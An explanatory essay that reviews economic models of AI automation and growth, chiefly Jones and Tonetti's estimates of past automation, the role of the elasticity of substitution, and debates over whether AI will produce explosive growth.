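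If people alone did a bottleneck task, its value would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew. Eventually that value would exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the task, and firms would automate it. This is Zeira's adoption rule with computing power in place of machines, and it removes the bottlenecks. People may keep some supplementary work, but only while their wages are below the cost of replacing them. If computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages end up at least as high as before AI. But wages no longer grow as fast as output, and labour's share falls to zero.

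The path to that outcome depends on whether computing power or algorithms limit automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when doing so becomes worthwhile, and wages change gradually. If algorithms are the obstacle, computing power is already cheap enough when a new system arrives, so firms adopt it at once and the wages of the people it replaces can drop suddenly.

In Restrepo's model, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast computing power grows. If computing power grows by 30% a year, and a 1% increase in research effort improves technology by one-third of a percent, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 40% a year. That is explosive by Davidson's definition, but the rate is constant because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. If people invested a constant share of output in computers, better technology would make computing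 power grow at an increasing rate, and his equations would produce accelerating growth too. His disagreement with Davidson and colleagues is therefore largely about whether a richer economy can keep expanding its supply of computers at an increasing rate.

Both of Restrepo's main conclusions, continued growth and a vanishing labour share, also require every bottleneck to have a finite automation cost. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) considers the case where one essential physical task cannot be automated. Labour then keeps a constant share of income while output continues to grow if production is Cobb–Douglas, but with σ below one, the task would eventually hold back growth as well.

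A task that takes a huge amount of computing power to automate delays explosive growth but doesn't prevent it. In Bara's numerical example, computing power grows by about 22% a year, and physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work. Machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The example has a workforce of only about half a million people, and one a thousand times larger would delay both dates by about 35 years. The gap between them would still be 80 years, and throughout it growth would depend partly on how easily the economy could make do with limited physical work.

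## Measuring how much the remaining human tasks hold growth back

How long human tasks can restrain growth depends on how many are left, how fast machines take them over and how far σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate all this from US data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Their 29 March 2026 version, which they still call preliminary, measures how much automation contributed to past growth and then simulates the future.

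### Why the gain from automation comes later

Firms in the model follow Zeira's adoption rule. If machines improve gradually, a firm switches a task when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to total factor productivity (TFP). Nakamura and Zeira considered this a defect of the 1998 model.

Jones and Tonetti remove the defect by assuming that machines keep improving after firms adopt them. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who costs $100 a day with a machine that also costs $100 a day. If the machine's productivity then grows 3.6% a year, while the worker's would have stayed the same, the same work costs $70 a day after ten years and $49 after twenty. The gain comes from moving the task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

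TFP growth in the model is therefore

baseline + α × (machines' lead).

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus productivity growth from any other source. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year, and α is the capital share.

How much of this growth we credit to automation depends partly on what we count. Automation contributes nothing if we count only the moment a task switches from people to machines, but it may account for nearly all of the growth if we also count the machines' later improvement. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies. Google, for example, added little in its first year but has added a great deal since.

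### Estimating the machines' lead

Official statistics cover output, capital, labour and income shares in American private business from 1950 to 2023, but they don't record which tasks machines did. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to work this out from the literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research instead. For each sector, they asked it to list at least 100 tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today and that people could in principle do. They then asked how far firms had automated each task at various dates.

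By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, businesses automated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. When σ is below one, this raises the effective productivity of labour by the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, which at σ = 0.3 is 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4% a year. The effective productivity of labour actually grew by 2.3% a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and the capital share averaged 0.35, so the machines' lead must have been about 3.6 points a year.

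A baseline near zero means that people have hardly become better at individual tasks, apart from the effect of more schooling, which the statistics already subtract. Jones and Tonetti guess that a graduate today, without a computer, would not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

They treat 3.6 points as a minimum because they assume that firms tend to automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at work people find hard, such as complicated mathematics, but bad at things people find easy, such as walking and seeing. The assumption is plausible, but it addresses only one way the estimate could be wrong.

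Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that the capital share would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42% in 2023. Machines' faster improvement would have affected a shrinking share of the economy, and at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. The calculation assumes that machines and people would still have improved as fast as they actually did, but Jones and Tonetti accept that inventors would presumably have worked on different things.

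The results change a great deal with the inputs:

| Assumption for private business | Machines' lead (points a year, minimum) | TFP growth lost without automation after 1950 (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 0.1 | not reported |

A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. The last row, which assumes that machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, matters most. Under that assumption, the baseline rises to 1.1%, which accounts for nearly all TFP growth, and machines have almost no lead. In the software industry, the lead becomes negative.

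In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the "weak link" in their results. They put the machines' lead at five points or more and attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

The true automation rate may also be lower. ChatGPT had to choose tasks that already existed in 1950, so its lists leave out later work such as repairing computers. If inventors kept creating tasks for people, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argue, machines' share of all tasks rose more slowly than their share of the old ones.

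### How low is σ?

Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for σ partly on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Gechert and colleagues review such studies and argue for an average of 0.3, Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates include substitution that happens when firms automate more tasks as wages rise. Because σ excludes this substitution, it should be lower than the estimates.

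Computers provide a separate check on σ. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of private-business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If σ were above one, the resulting fall in the price of computing should have raised that share. This is good evidence that σ is below one for the work computers do, but it doesn't distinguish 0.3 from 0.9, the value in the studies of tasks within industries that Nakamura and Zeira cite. The next calculation shows that the difference matters a lot.

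### What infinitely productive AI would add

Suppose AI became infinitely productive at a group of tasks that now receives a share s of income. If nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. At σ = 1/2 the exponent is one, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, earns half of labour's two-thirds share of income, so s is one-third. At σ = 0.3 they find that free cognitive work would raise output by 18%, though the formula gives about 19%. At σ = 0.9, free software would raise output by 20%, and free cognitive work would multiply it by 38.

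The managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* in summer 2026 also reports a figure of 19%, in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). This is described as the gain from replacing all cognitive labour, which is taken to be half of all inputs. With a share of one half, the formula gives 19% if σ is about 0.2.

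These gains are small partly because the calculation holds the output of every other task fixed. The people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing in it. Suppose instead that they all move to the remaining human tasks and are as productive there as the people already doing them. Before AI, machines' tasks, cognitive work and other human work each receive a third of income. Afterwards the cognitive term drops out and the labour in other human work doubles, so at σ = 0.3 output is multiplied by

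(1/3 + 1/3 × 2^(−7/3))^(−3/7) = 1.48.

The gain is 48%, more than twice as large. If people also kept investing a constant share of their income until the capital stock had grown in proportion to output, output would end up about 2.7 times as high. These two calculations are not Jones and Tonetti's, and they are optimistic in one respect, since an accountant cannot quickly become a good nurse or electrician. But they show that the 18% estimate, which covers only the immediate effect, is a poor guide to the eventual effect.

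### Simulating the next decades

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks. Output rises, and some of it pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. They assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year and that 1% more research effort eventually increases the stock of ideas by one-third of a percent.

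In Jones and Tonetti's model, if AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. The path is indistinguishable for 75 years whether they assume full automation, always reserve about 3% of tasks for people, or let the human share shrink towards zero without reaching it.

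If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones raised the growth figure for 2040 to 13%.

In the faster case, the intervals between dates are more useful than the dates themselves, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the usual American rate. The simulation makes more sense as a forecast that growth would approach 10% about 20 years after machines everywhere began improving like computers.

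Jones and Tonetti also derive a number that determines whether the flywheel eventually produces an explosion when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. It is approximately

[people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / growth of total output.

Growth explodes if the number is above one. It is about 2 in the computer case and 0.95 in the case based on past patterns, where growth would slowly climb to 19% a year and stay there. This forecast is very sensitive to the automation rate and σ. Halving the automation rate lowers the number to about 0.57 and long-run growth to only 1.3%. Setting σ to 0.5 raises the number to 1.3, and growth explodes. In Jones and Tonetti's January version, the number was above one even in the case based on past patterns.

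The forecast for the next few decades has been steadier. If AI resembled earlier automation, the projected extra income in 2060 was 19% in January, 13% in March and 15% in Jones's slides from May. The model still cannot determine where growth would end up.

Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, even if growth is slow. He also argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward. Raising output requires strengthening nearly every link, while someone who uses AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one.

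### Objections to the slow forecasts

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it captures what is new about AI. In the model, the stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. But inventors have always had that incentive, and the historical automation rate already reflects it, which weakens the objection. The objection would matter if AI made research easier to direct, which Coey also thinks possible.

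A related complaint is that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than the rest of the economy advances. Davidson and colleagues separate software research from other fields, and their simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input, which companies could accumulate by investing in AI. Epoch's GATE model already includes such workers. The slow forecasts therefore depend both on the data and on modelling choices that other economists have made differently.

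Coey's remaining doubt is about tasks that people and machines do together. Jones and Tonetti assume that each task is done entirely by one or the other, and that a better computer never makes a person better at a human task. If AI helped a nurse or an electrician work faster, the weak links would improve by more than 0.5% a year. Coey does not estimate how much faster they would improve, and acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

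Less than three weeks after Coey's essay, Jones and Tonetti published the March version with the computer-industry case, which the introduction to their January version did not include. The case partly answers the charge that they only extrapolate the past, but the only assumption it changes is how fast machines improve.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor disagreed more directly in July 2026. The blogger expects robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person to arrive around 2030, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and notes that the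 data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

The dispute is mainly about robots. If the blogger is right about them, Jones and Tonetti's model also predicts explosive growth, since it includes a case in which machines take over every task. The evidence for the early date comes largely from AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks, and the least certain part of the argument is the inference from that progress to physical work such as wiring a house. σ would still matter once human labour is no longer the bottleneck, contrary to the blogger's claim, because the blogger expects energy to limit growth after 2030 and σ would determine how much.

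Jones uses two cases to explain why he expects delays. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they raced each other in 2005. Both cases show that a task can take longer to automate than early successes suggest, but they are weak evidence of how long a more general system would take.

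### Two forecasts from 2024

In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of such predictions, lists his estimate as 0.07. Also in 2024, Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and calculated 0.7 percentage points a year. After ten years, AI would have made the economy about 0.7% more productive by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% more productive by theirs.

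The tenfold gap came from different readings of the evidence about the AI of the time. According to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), Acemoglu based his forecast on the kinds of tasks that AI models were then meant to perform. Such a forecast can be right about those tasks and still miss most of the effect if AI later learns many others.
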